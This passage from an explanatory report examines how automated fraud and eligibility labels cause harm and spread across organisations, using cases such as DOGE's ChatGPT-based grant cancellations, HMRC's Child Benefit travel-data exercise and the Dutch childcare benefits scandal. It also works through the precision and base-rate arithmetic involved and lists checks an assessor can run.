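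Software carried out most of the steps at MiDAS and the bank, but people carried out nearly all of them when the US government canceled humanities grants in April 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump created in January 2025, ran the process. McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, described how they did it in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

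The endowment's staff had rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox of DOGE then pasted short descriptions of the grants rated "not applicable" into ChatGPT. He began the prompt with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

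The question was so broad that ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a project to recover damaged ancient Jewish texts, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Fortune (2026) reported that a museum lost $350,000 for a new heating and ventilation system.

The labels do not explain all the cancellations. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed for the grantees' side, the two men selected more than 1,000 grants as DEI, then extended the cuts to remaining grants from the Biden years that did not fit the new administration's priorities. By April 3, 97 percent of the active grants had been cancelled. A "no" must therefore have protected very few grantees, which an assessor would have discovered by listing what followed from each answer.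 Fox had also been sorting grants by keyword before he used ChatGPT, so a similar purge could probably have happened without it. ChatGPT mainly gave people with no background in the humanities a quick way to produce reasons.

Before the letters went out, the endowment's acting chair told DOGE that many of the explanations "mischaracterized" the grants, according to the Authors Guild, another plaintiff. But the chair also conceded that the decision was DOGE's, and DOGE sent the letters itself. The cancellations came 22 days after DOGE arrived.

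Grantees faced further consequences after the letter. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing about the antiquities trade, had to take a year's leave to accept a $60,000 grant and lost the grant before the year began. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because endowment money paid for it. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, but they show why the "whom it affects" column should include people who have already made plans around a payment.

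In court, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. In May 2026, thirteen months after the cancellations, McMahon ruled them unconstitutional and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The endowment has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

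### When every stage passes its own test

An agency might respond to such cases by testing each stage separately. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Christina Ilvento and Meena Jagadeesan proved in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) that such testing can miss severe unfairness, even in a pipeline with only two stages.

They use a standard called individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to rate how different any two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. The two people's chances of a given outcome may then differ by no more than that rating. Suppose Dana and another claimant, Sam, are rated 0.01 apart. If Dana has a 30 percent chance of losing a payment, Sam's chance must be between 29 and 31 percent.

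The partition example shows how two fair stages can combine into an unfair process. In a version with benefit claims, the agency divides all claimants into two fixed groups, with Dana in group A and Sam in group B. Each month it tosses a coin to decide which group to review. Everyone has a 50 percent chance of review, so this stage is fair. The reviewing officer then stops every payment if the group is A and none if it is B. The officer treats everyone within a group identically, so an auditor who compares people within a group finds this stage fair too.

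Yet Dana is certain to lose the payment if selected, and Sam is certain to keep it. Their chances of losing it then differ by 1, although the two people are only 0.01 apart. Before the coin toss, Dana's chance of losing the payment is 50 percent and Sam's is zero, which is still 50 times the permitted difference. Neither audit detects this unfairness, because it lies in how the officer treats one group compared with the other. In practice, the proof means that whoever designs the later stage has to account for how the earlier one forms its groups.

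We can't infer anything about total harm from this result, so it isn't evidence that a pipeline's harm is unbounded. The gap can't exceed 1, whether the loss is a day's delay or a home, and whether it affects two claimants or two million. An agency that wrongly stopped everybody's payment would have a gap of zero and would pass the fairness test while doing the most damage possible.

Not every chain of classifiers behaves this way. Suppose Dana and Sam go through five independent checks, each of which judges them separately from other claimants. If their chances of passing each check differ by at most 0.01, their chances of passing all five differ by at most 0.05, so unfairness builds up gradually. The sudden jump in the partition example happens only when a later stage treats a person differently depending on who else is in the group.

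MiDAS applied its decision rules to one claimant at a time, so the proof doesn't explain its failures. The proof would apply to an office where each officer receives a batch of flagged claims and stops the ten that look worst. Dana might then lose a payment in a batch of honest claimants but keep it in a batch of fraudulent ones. An assessor can check for this by marking every action that depends on other people's cases, then running pairs of nearly identical test claims through the whole pipeline, with the two claims in each pair placed in different batches.

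## Counting the people wrongly flagged

An action list shows what a label can do to one person. To estimate the total harm, an assessor must also work out how many people will wrongly receive the label.

### The arithmetic

Suppose Dana's agency runs its classifier on 1,000,000 claims, of which 2 percent are ineligible. The classifier labels 90 percent of the ineligible claims and 5 percent of the eligible ones "review".

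- Of the 20,000 ineligible claims, it flags 90 percent, which is 18,000.
- Of the 980,000 honest claims, it flags 5 percent, which is 49,000.
- The agency ends up with 67,000 flags. Only 18,000 of them are right, so the precision is about 27 percent.

The classifier labels 949,000 of the million claims correctly, so its vendor could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate. But software that never flagged anybody would be 98 percent accurate. An assessor should therefore ignore overall accuracy and ask for two separate rates: the share of ineligible claims that the classifier catches (*s*) and the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags (*f*). If *b* is the base rate, then:

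precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The number of wrong flags is the number of claims multiplied by (1 − *b*) × *f*. The table shows how both results change for a million claims. The rates are invented, and real ones have to come from tests.

| Scenario | Base rate | Ineligible claims caught | Honest claims flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
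| Starting example | 2% | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| Fraud is rarer | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8% |
| Fraud is more common | 10% | 90% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| Higher threshold | 2% | 70% | 1% | 14,000 | 9,800 | 59% |
| Lower threshold | 2% | 97% | 15% | 19,400 | 147,000 | 12% |

Precision alone is a poor guide to total harm, because the base rate greatly affects precision but barely changes the number of people wrongly flagged. The agency would wrongly flag about 45,000 people at 67 percent precision and about 50,000 at 8 percent.

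If the agency moved from the higher threshold to the one in the starting example, it would catch 4,000 more ineligible claims and wrongly flag 39,200 more honest ones, or about ten for each extra catch. Whoever sets the threshold should look at this ratio, because the overall precision of 27 percent makes the change seem better than it is.

An agency can rarely work all this out from its own case files. Officers investigate the flagged claims, so the agency learns how many of those were ineligible. It can't learn the base rate or the share of ineligible claims that the classifier catches unless officers also investigate a random sample of the claims it didn't flag.

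### A pilot with 200,000 families

A British attempt to find Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad provides a real example of these numbers. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families and estimates that it loses £270 million a year to fraud and error. Parents who claim for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments to a family that has emigrated can continue for years.

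The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families by data matching. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline records and identified 4,262 people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

HMRC dropped 79 of these matches for reasons such as the claimant's death or a government posting abroad. Experienced staff then checked payroll tax records and removed another 527 people who seemed to still have a job in the UK. HMRC opened inquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61 percent of them ineligible, compared with about 50 percent in its other Child Benefit inquiries.

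By the standards of fraud detection this was a good result, but HMRC had also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families. They were only about 0.7 percent of the eligible families in the sample but 39 percent of all the families whose payments were suspended. The difference is due to the low base rate, since the pilot found only 2,245 ineligible claims among 200,000.

HMRC expected to find around 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. At the pilot's ratio, it would also have suspended payments to about 47,000 eligible families. In its equality assessment, HMRC estimated that the eligible people affected would make up less than 1 percent of recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden". One percent of recipients is 69,000 families. At current rates, a family with two children would lose £44.95 a week while its payments were suspended.

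### What HMRC changed before the rollout

HMRC changed the process it had piloted when it expanded the exercise in August 2025. Most importantly, it no longer did the payroll check before suspending payments. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the inquiry, by which time families had lost their payments. Staff working on the exercise agreed to the change at a workshop in May 2025, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

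At the same workshop, they lengthened the letter sent to people who had traveled to most European countries. The new version had 14 pages and more than 70 questions, and HMRC had not tested it. It made a wrong flag harder to correct, though it did not change who was flagged.

HMRC did not plan the third change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The Home Office was now searching five years of travel records instead of 12 months, so a long stay abroad in 2021 could lead to a suspension in 2025. HMRC missed this because about the same proportion of claimants matched as before. A steady rate of flags is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is still flagging the same sort of people.

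A cross-government board approved the wider use of the data in July 2025 based on the pilot. HMRC had not told the board about the changes it was planning, and no rule required it to.

By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 inquiries and suspended the payments in every one. It told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made these decisions. This gave the families little protection, because staff suspended the payments before anyone could reply.

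### Families who had never left

The payroll check had partly made up for known weaknesses in the travel records. Airlines submit passengers' details before departure, so the records include people who booked a flight and never took it. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at departure. The records also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or train seemed to have stayed abroad.

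Northern Ireland had the worst results. A family could fly out of Northern Ireland, return through the Republic and cross the land border without creating any record of coming home. HMRC opened inquiries into 826 claimants there, and 744 of them, or 90 percent, turned out to be eligible.

MPs asked why the pilot had not revealed this. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, replied in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that it had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which might have been too few. This is not very convincing, and it is more likely that nobody sorted the results by region. If even two-thirds of those 140 people had been eligible, compared with 39 percent in the pilot as a whole, sorting would have made the difference obvious.

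### Why the pilot's error rate did not carry over

The National Audit Office calculates that 38 percent of the matches HMRC investigated in the rollout were ineligible, compared with 54 percent in the pilot. The pilot figure is lower than the 61 percent given earlier because it includes the 527 people the payroll check removed before any inquiry.

The missing payroll check increased the number of suspensions, but it doesn't explain the whole fall, because both percentages count the people whom that check cleared, whether before or after suspension. A simplified version that HMRC ran in October and November cleared 5,327 families, most of whom would probably have kept their payments if HMRC had checked first. Without those families, about 49 percent of the suspended claimants would have been ineligible, still well below 61 percent.

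HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, once problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof, and HMRC says its simplified payroll check also favored claimants. Some of the families it counted as eligible may therefore live abroad. The longer search period probably also contributed to the fall, since it could flag parents for an absence that had ended before their child was born. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed.

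A pilot's error rate applies only to the process tested. HMRC's pilot used 12 months of travel records, a payroll check by experienced staff and a requirement for documents, but all three had changed by November 2025. An assessor should list every difference between the pilot and the planned launch, including staffing. If any difference could affect who gets flagged or how people clear themselves, the agency needs a new estimate of the error rate.

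HMRC could have estimated how many people it was wrongly flagging with little work. It had opened about 2,000 inquiries by mid-September, when it began opening thousands a week. If someone experienced had looked up the payroll records of 100 of those claimants, they would probably have found about 20 with jobs in the UK.

### Why the counts range from 8,000 to 17,000

Published counts of the eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended range from over 8,000 to over 17,000. The highest count comes from John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, who told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that HMRC had confirmed that 17,048 of the claimants were eligible. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* used this figure.

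That count was too high because HMRC had included people whom it had screened but never investigated. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter from March, reports that HMRC later discovered the error. The corrected count was 13,700. In *Child Benefit*, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) had given an earlier figure of 14,994 for the end of November. That figure probably had the same fault, because HMRC now puts that month's total at 10,800.

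The lowest figure, "over 8000" eligible claimants, comes from the National Audit Office's press release. It includes the 8,829 people whose eligibility HMRC confirmed through its inquiries, but not the 5,327 cleared by the late payroll check. Those 5,327 had also lost their payments, so a count of everyone affected has to include them.

| Data up to | Eligible claimants | What to know about the count |
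|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | Probably too high because of recording errors |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | Too high because of recording errors |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | Corrected, with about 500 inquiries still open |
| April 2026 | 8,829 | Leaves out people cleared by the payroll check |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | Includes them |
| 27 July 2026 | About 14,400 | About 100 inquiries still open |

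The July figure, from a letter by Marks (2026), is the best available. In the same letter, Marks puts the number of ineligible claimants at about 9,300, or 39 percent of closed cases.

That percentage rose from 8 percent at the end of December to 41 percent two months later, while the inquiries were under way. Eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly, whereas many of those who had left the country never replied, and HMRC closed their cases last. At the January hearing, when HMRC had confirmed only 5 percent of the whole group as ineligible, the committee's chair called this "a lot of pain to have gone through". Marks correctly predicted a final figure of 30 to 50 percent. If honest people answer first, estimating an error rate from the first cases to close is likely to make the classifier look worse than it is.

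The final figure is not exact either. HMRC ends the claims of people who do not reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible parents who had moved house or given up. Its count of ineligible claimants fell by about 300 between March and July, as some people successfully challenged its decisions.

### What the exercise achieved

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had hoped for £128 million in the first year, but it opened fewer inquiries than planned and found fewer ineligible claims. In September, Marks told MPs to expect less than the £350 million originally forecast over five years.

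HMRC also reacted quickly, while Michigan took years to deal with MiDAS. Within two to four weeks of the problems becoming clear in mid-October 2025, HMRC had stopped opening inquiries, brought back a payroll check and begun restoring payments. By mid-November it had finished 76 percent of the inquiries into people it found eligible, and by the end of December it had finished 93 percent.

HMRC opened about 9,800 inquiries in the two weeks from 13 October, roughly two-fifths of the total, just as the problems were coming to light. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, families had waited for their money. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

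The auditors do not want HMRC to abandon the method. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said that it "should not be discouraged from pursuing innovative ways to reduce fraud and error". The chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the approach promising but the rollout "poorly managed", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. They have a good case, because travel records led HMRC to thousands of ineligible claims it would otherwise have struggled to find, and the alternative it considered was to make every family reconfirm its eligibility periodically.

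The immediate suspensions are much harder to defend, because waiting a month for a reply would have cost little. A month's Child Benefit for 9,300 families of average size comes to about £1.6 million at current rates. Even if HMRC recovered none of it, the loss would be less than 3 percent of the estimated savings. HMRC took the pilot's 61 percent as support for suspending payments immediately, but when it restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave families a month to respond before suspending payments.

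### Suspension in California, investigation in Britain

California made the same choice on a much larger scale. In December 2020, its Employment Development Department (EDD) hired Pondera, a fraud-detection company owned by Thomson Reuters, to review 10 million unemployment claims from the pandemic. The software flagged 1.1 million of them, according to a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group (described in StateScoop: *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint*). These flags were separate from Bank of America's filter on its cardholders' theft reports.

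The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) found that EDD stopped payment on all 1.1 million claims without warning anyone. More than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims, about 54 percent of those flagged, got their accounts unfrozen only after weeks of missed payments.

The true share of wrong flags was probably higher, because some honest people never respond to an identity check. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that many workers had already used up their benefits when EDD contacted them, so they had little reason to reply. Others may have given up after failing to get their documents through. At one point in 2020, EDD's field offices each held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail.

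If most of the 10 million claims were honest, the software wrongly flagged only 6 or 7 percent of the honest ones, close to the 5 percent in the opening example. Its precision was up to 46 percent because fraud was unusually common during the pandemic, mainly in temporary federal programs that have since ended. Fraud has historically made up less than 1 percent of California's unemployment claims, according to KQED's *Why are California unemployment checks so hard to get*. At that base rate, software that wrongly flagged the same share of honest claims would have a precision below 15 percent, even if it caught every fraudulent claim. A state that kept using such a tool after the emergency would need to remeasure its precision.

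The Guardian reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of the housing benefit claims flagged for review by a model at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were legitimate. That error rate is higher than California's known one. But a flag from the British model led to an investigation instead of a suspension, so a wrongly flagged claimant would normally have faced delay and worry, not the loss of several weeks' income. Comparing precision alone would rank the British model as more harmful, although California's almost certainly did more harm.

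Dana's agency faces the same choice. If it stops payments for four weeks during each review, its 49,000 wrong flags will cause 196,000 weeks of missed income. If it keeps paying, staff will waste a lot of work on 49,000 unnecessary reviews, but few people are likely to lose their homes as a result.

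## Following a label into other organisations' systems

So far, only Dana's agency has acted on its label. If it shares the label, a debt collector or a housing office can act on it too, and the harm they do won't appear in the agency's own figures. Clearing Dana's claim may not end that harm, because the agency can correct its own file but has no control over copies held elsewhere.

### How a label leaves the agency

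Labels reach other organisations by several routes. Agencies enter them in databases that other agencies can search. Some laws require companies to report what their classifiers find, as American law does for images of child sexual abuse. Credit agencies sell their scores to lenders. Labels are hardest to trace when someone finds a useful column in a file and builds something on it without anyone having agreed to that use.

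A model's predictions often end up in files or logs that other teams can read, and those teams may feed them into their own systems without telling the model's owner. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers called the people and systems that use predictions this way "undeclared consumers". They warned that engineers working to a deadline will naturally use the most convenient signal unless access restrictions or strict service agreements stop them.

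The paper is mainly about the cost of maintaining software, and it gives no figures for how often this happens. But the same mechanism can hurt people. Suppose a city housing office reads Dana's score from a shared file and moves anyone above 0.80 to the back of the queue. The agency then retrains its model, and the new version gives almost everybody a higher score. The agency raises its own threshold to 0.90 to keep the number of reviews steady. It doesn't know that the housing office uses the score, so it doesn't warn them. The office keeps its threshold at 0.80, and many more people now wait longer for a home.

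A label's meaning can also change when it passes to another organisation. At Dana's agency, "review" is only a request to check a claim, and most of the flagged claims are honest. A list of names doesn't include that information. If the list reaches the housing office under the heading "fraud cases", a reasonable clerk will assume that someone has proved fraud. Sculley and colleagues write that in a robust system, a prediction would come with information about the model that produced it and how others should use it.

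Gilman argues that fraud accusations are now permanent data points that can limit where people live and work for the rest of their lives. In Michigan, false accusations from MiDAS also damaged people's credit scores. Some could not get a home as a result, and a landlord could reject them without having heard of MiDAS.

### What the Dutch model did, and what law and officials did

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how far a label can spread within a government, but many accounts blame the wrong software. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount after the year ends. For well over a decade, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than was fair. A parliamentary committee called this an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

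From 2013, the authority used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications from 0 to 1, and staff reviewed the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, which the Dutch data-protection authority ruled discriminatory. The model therefore unfairly influenced whom officials investigated, but it did not determine how much anybody owed.

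The tax authority's and the courts' interpretation of the law determined the size of the debts. A parent who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill could lose the benefit for the whole year. Someone who had received €15,000 and lacked receipts for €500 might have to repay all €15,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this interpretation until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reduce its demands in proportion.

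Officials also chose how to investigate. In 2014 they stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the childminding agency that the families used. A July 2026 letter from the Dutch finance ministry, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), lists the conduct that can now count as bias against a parent:

- stopping the benefit without assessing the individual case
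- demanding too wide a range of documents
- running a "zero tolerance" investigation
- failing to ask for more information when something was missing
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity

Officials could do all of these things without a model, and compensation covers benefit years from 2005, eight years before the authority introduced one. The model probably increased the harm to people without Dutch nationality, but it is hard to say by how much because the official compensation figures don't separate the parents whom the model selected from everyone else.

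Sources often confuse this model with SyRI, which the Dutch social affairs ministry ran. SyRI combined records from several public bodies to look for possible fraud, mostly in particular neighborhoods. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. SyRI did not produce the childcare debts, and an assessor should be wary of any source that says it did.

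### The Dutch fraud list

Suspicions spread through a separate database, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. From 2013 until February 2020, tax staff used it to record signs of possible fraud by more than 270,000 people. The FSV covered taxes as well as benefits, and it was not a classifier. Some entries recorded only that another authority, such as the police, had asked for information about someone.

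The data-protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over the list in 2022. It found that entries were often wrong or out of date, and that the tax authority had kept them for far too long and secured them poorly. An investigation by the accounting firm PwC, commissioned by the finance ministry, found that the tax authority had also shared information from the list with other public bodies. Often nobody had tested the suspicions that these bodies received.

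Within the tax authority, an entry could affect how debt collectors treated someone. The authority refused some people on the list a payment arrangement or debt restructuring. Parents could also lose the chance of an affordable repayment plan if officials decided that they had acted with "intent or gross negligence". A parent might therefore owe an enormous debt under the law and then, because of a label, lose the usual ways of coping with it, a combination more dangerous than either step looks by itself.

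### Children in care and the cost of compensation

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, initially found that the authorities had taken 1,115 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2020. Later counts passed 2,000, partly because the government had recognized more parents as victims. Some of these children would have been taken into care anyway, so the figures don't show that the scandal caused the removals. In 2022 the office compared affected families with similar unaffected families and found no sign that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely.

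That comparison is better evidence than the raw count, but it describes an average, so it can't rule out that debt was the deciding factor in some families. The government has since promised to help these young people. Its September 2026 letter to parliament, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (1848.nl, 2026), refers to an accumulation of state interventions that began with the wrongful demands for repayment.

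By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognized 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). About 14,740 of those recognized, a third, had not passed a quick first check and were recognized only after a fuller assessment, in which staff had more time and information and parents had more room to tell their story. A quick check of the file evidently misses many wrong labels.

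The latest count, from October 2026, is about 70,000 applicants and 44,000 recognized parents, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Some of the 44,000 may not have been victims. The newspaper NRC reported in June that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The Dutch Ministry of Finance rejects this, partly because its mailing records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. The ministry refuses to reassess the parents it has recognized, so the true number will probably remain unknown.

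The Dutch government told the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that the budget for the whole recovery operation was €11.3 billion in March. By October it was approaching €12 billion, not all of which had been spent. Every recognized parent is entitled to at least €30,000. The average award at the end of 2025 was €40,418, and the awards total less than €1.8 billion. The operation also has to deal with parents' debts, pay for additional damage, support families through their municipalities, and compensate children and former partners.

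By June 2026, parents had made more than 20,000 claims for additional damage. According to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), the government wants to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027 but is expected to miss that date, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

### A medical photograph and a police investigation

The Dutch labels moved mainly between parts of one state, but in a case Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in August 2022, a label moved from a company to a charity and then to the police. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. A doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the child recovered.

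Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier that looks for previously unseen abuse images flagged them. Two days after taking the pictures, Mark lost access to his Google account, including his email, contacts and family photographs. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number and could no longer receive the security codes for other accounts. People whom Meta has wrongly banned describe similar losses.

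American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. A company can be liable for failing to report but is largely protected if it reports an innocent parent, so it has good reason to report doubtful cases. San Francisco police obtained warrants for Mark's searches, location history, messages and files, and concluded that no crime had occurred.

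The police had evidence that cleared Mark, but the investigator told him that only Google could restore his account. Mark sent Google the police report, and Google still refused. If Google had also added the pictures' digital fingerprints to a bank of known abuse images that companies share, other platforms might have blocked the pictures too.

Detecting new images can lead the police to children who are being abused now, and it may be impossible to tell from a photograph alone that a nurse asked for it. The police also looked at the evidence and rejected the label, as people are expected to do under the containment claim. Their decision protected Mark from prosecution, but officers had already searched much of his private life, and the decision had no effect on the account.

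### How many abuse reports the police can use

In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC and judged 106,353 of them, or 52 percent, relevant under German criminal law. A report can be accurate but concern something that is legal in Germany, so the other 48 percent were not all classifier errors. The 52 percent figure measures how useful the reports were to the German police, not how precise the companies' software was.

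The Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to data that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. They confirmed that 852 contained child sexual abuse material, and they could act on 409. Another 471 did not contain such material. The council reported in 2022 that the police nevertheless kept the data of people they had cleared. An innocent parent could therefore remain in a police file about child abuse after an officer had found nothing wrong with the picture.

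Reports involving generative AI have made the totals harder to interpret. NCMEC received about 67,000 of them in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of these 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected for training AI models. NCMEC could not use Amazon's reports because they did not include the source of the material. Amazon said it would rather report too much than miss a case.

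Reports without a suspect are unlikely to send the police to the wrong house, but somebody still has to process them. They are also why a million reports is weak evidence of a million crimes. An assessor who finds a figure like this should ask how many of the reports the recipient could act on, and how many people the recipient cleared.

### A correct alert and the wrong shopper

A correct label can still harm the wrong person if someone acting on it mistakes who it refers to. On November 7, 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in Bromley, south-east London, ordered Monia Indge, who has terminal cancer, to leave. Security guards escorted her out without explaining why, and the company banned her from its stores nationwide. She later learned that an employee had confused her with someone flagged by Facewatch, a facial recognition system, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient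 Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026).

Sainsbury's apologised ten days later, acknowledged human error and offered a £150 voucher. Two weeks before the Bromley incident, staff at another branch had wrongly told a customer, Oleh Sinkevych, to leave. Facewatch accepts a share of the responsibility but maintains that its system "correctly flagged the individuals it was looking for" in both cases and that the human check failed.

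If Facewatch is right, a test of its software would record both alerts as successes. Neither shopper would count as a false positive, because the system had flagged someone else and an employee then applied the label to the wrong person. An assessor should therefore test whether staff can find the right person from an alert, in a busy shop and with the picture they would receive.

Such mistakes could spread further as more shops adopt Facewatch. More than 125 British retailers use it, and Sainsbury's is introducing it in 200 stores this year. The database contains people whom someone has accused of theft, aggression or other antisocial behaviour, but who may not have been convicted. Anyone assessing the system should find out who can add a face, who checks the accusation and which shops receive alerts.

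### When the score is the decision

Facewatch and Sainsbury's largely agree about who made the mistake. Often, though, the organisation that produces a label says the recipient makes the decision, while the recipient says it relied on the label. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its business customers made the decisions. European data-protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If SCHUFA had not made a decision, those restrictions did not apply to it.

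The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice also noted that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the law, because the lender would have to explain a decision without knowing its logic, and SCHUFA, which knew the logic, would have no duty to explain it.

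Scoring remains legal under this ruling. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If lenders treat a score as one minor factor among many, producing it probably doesn't count as a decision.

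So the legal status of a score depends on what somebody else does with it. Dana's agency might send its scores to a housing office as background information and learn a year later that the office had rejected nearly everyone above 0.80. If the agency were in the EU, a court might well extend the reasoning in SCHUFA to those scores. An agency that says "we only provide the score" is making a claim about how the recipient uses it, and can't know whether that claim is true without checking.

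### Checks an assessor can run

The assessor should first list everyone who receives the label. Data-sharing agreements are a good start, but they leave out undeclared recipients, so the assessor should also check who has permission to read the database, which files the system exports on a schedule, and which reports the law requires. Access logs should cover at least a year, because some users may run a job only once a year.

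The assessor then asks each recipient what it thinks the label means, without first supplying the official definition. At Dana's agency, the results might look like this:

| Recipient | How it gets the label | What it takes "review" to mean | How it learns that the agency has withdrawn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-collection team | File sent every night | Offer no installment plan | The next night's file |
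| Housing office | List emailed every month | Suspected fraudster | It doesn't |
| Police fraud unit | Searches the database | Known to the agency | Only if an officer searches again |
| Outside contractor | Copy made two years ago | Confirmed fraud | It doesn't |

Only the debt-collection team would hear about a correction promptly, and even that team has misunderstood the label. The agency could fix much of this without changing the model. It could send an explanation and an expiry date with every label, stop the monthly email, and have the contractor delete its copy.

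To find recipients who are missing from the list, the agency can close access by default and make every user apply for it again. Unlisted users who rely on the label will complain when their systems stop working. The agency should keep the closure short and have staff ready to restore access, since one of those systems might be protecting somebody.

Tracking copies of a label is harder. One method is to create a dummy claimant with an unusual invented name, flag the claim, and search for the name in other systems some weeks later. The recipients must agree beforehand, or the test could set off a real investigation. This search will not find old archives. In 2026, almost six years after the Dutch parliament's first report on the scandal, investigators were examining a data vault at the finance ministry. NPO Radio 1 reported that it held sensitive documents and personal data that the ministry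 had not given to the parliamentary inquiry.

The last test is to withdraw the dummy claimant's label and check every recipient after a day, a week and a month. The assessor must also check whether each recipient has reversed what it did because of the label, since a housing office could delete the word "review" but leave the claimant lower in the queue. This test covers only the routes that the agency knows about, so the assessor should also ask the recipients what information they still hold on perhaps 50 real people whom officers cleared a year ago and who have given permission.

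EU law already requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The organisation must also tell the person the data describes who the recipients are, if that person asks. A recipient such as the police may have legal reasons to keep its copy, in which case the agency should at least ask it to attach the correction. If the agency can't withdraw a label after sending it, an officer should confirm the label from the evidence before the agency sends it, unless the law or an immediate danger to someone requires the agency to act sooner.

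## Checking whether errors repeat or reinforce themselves

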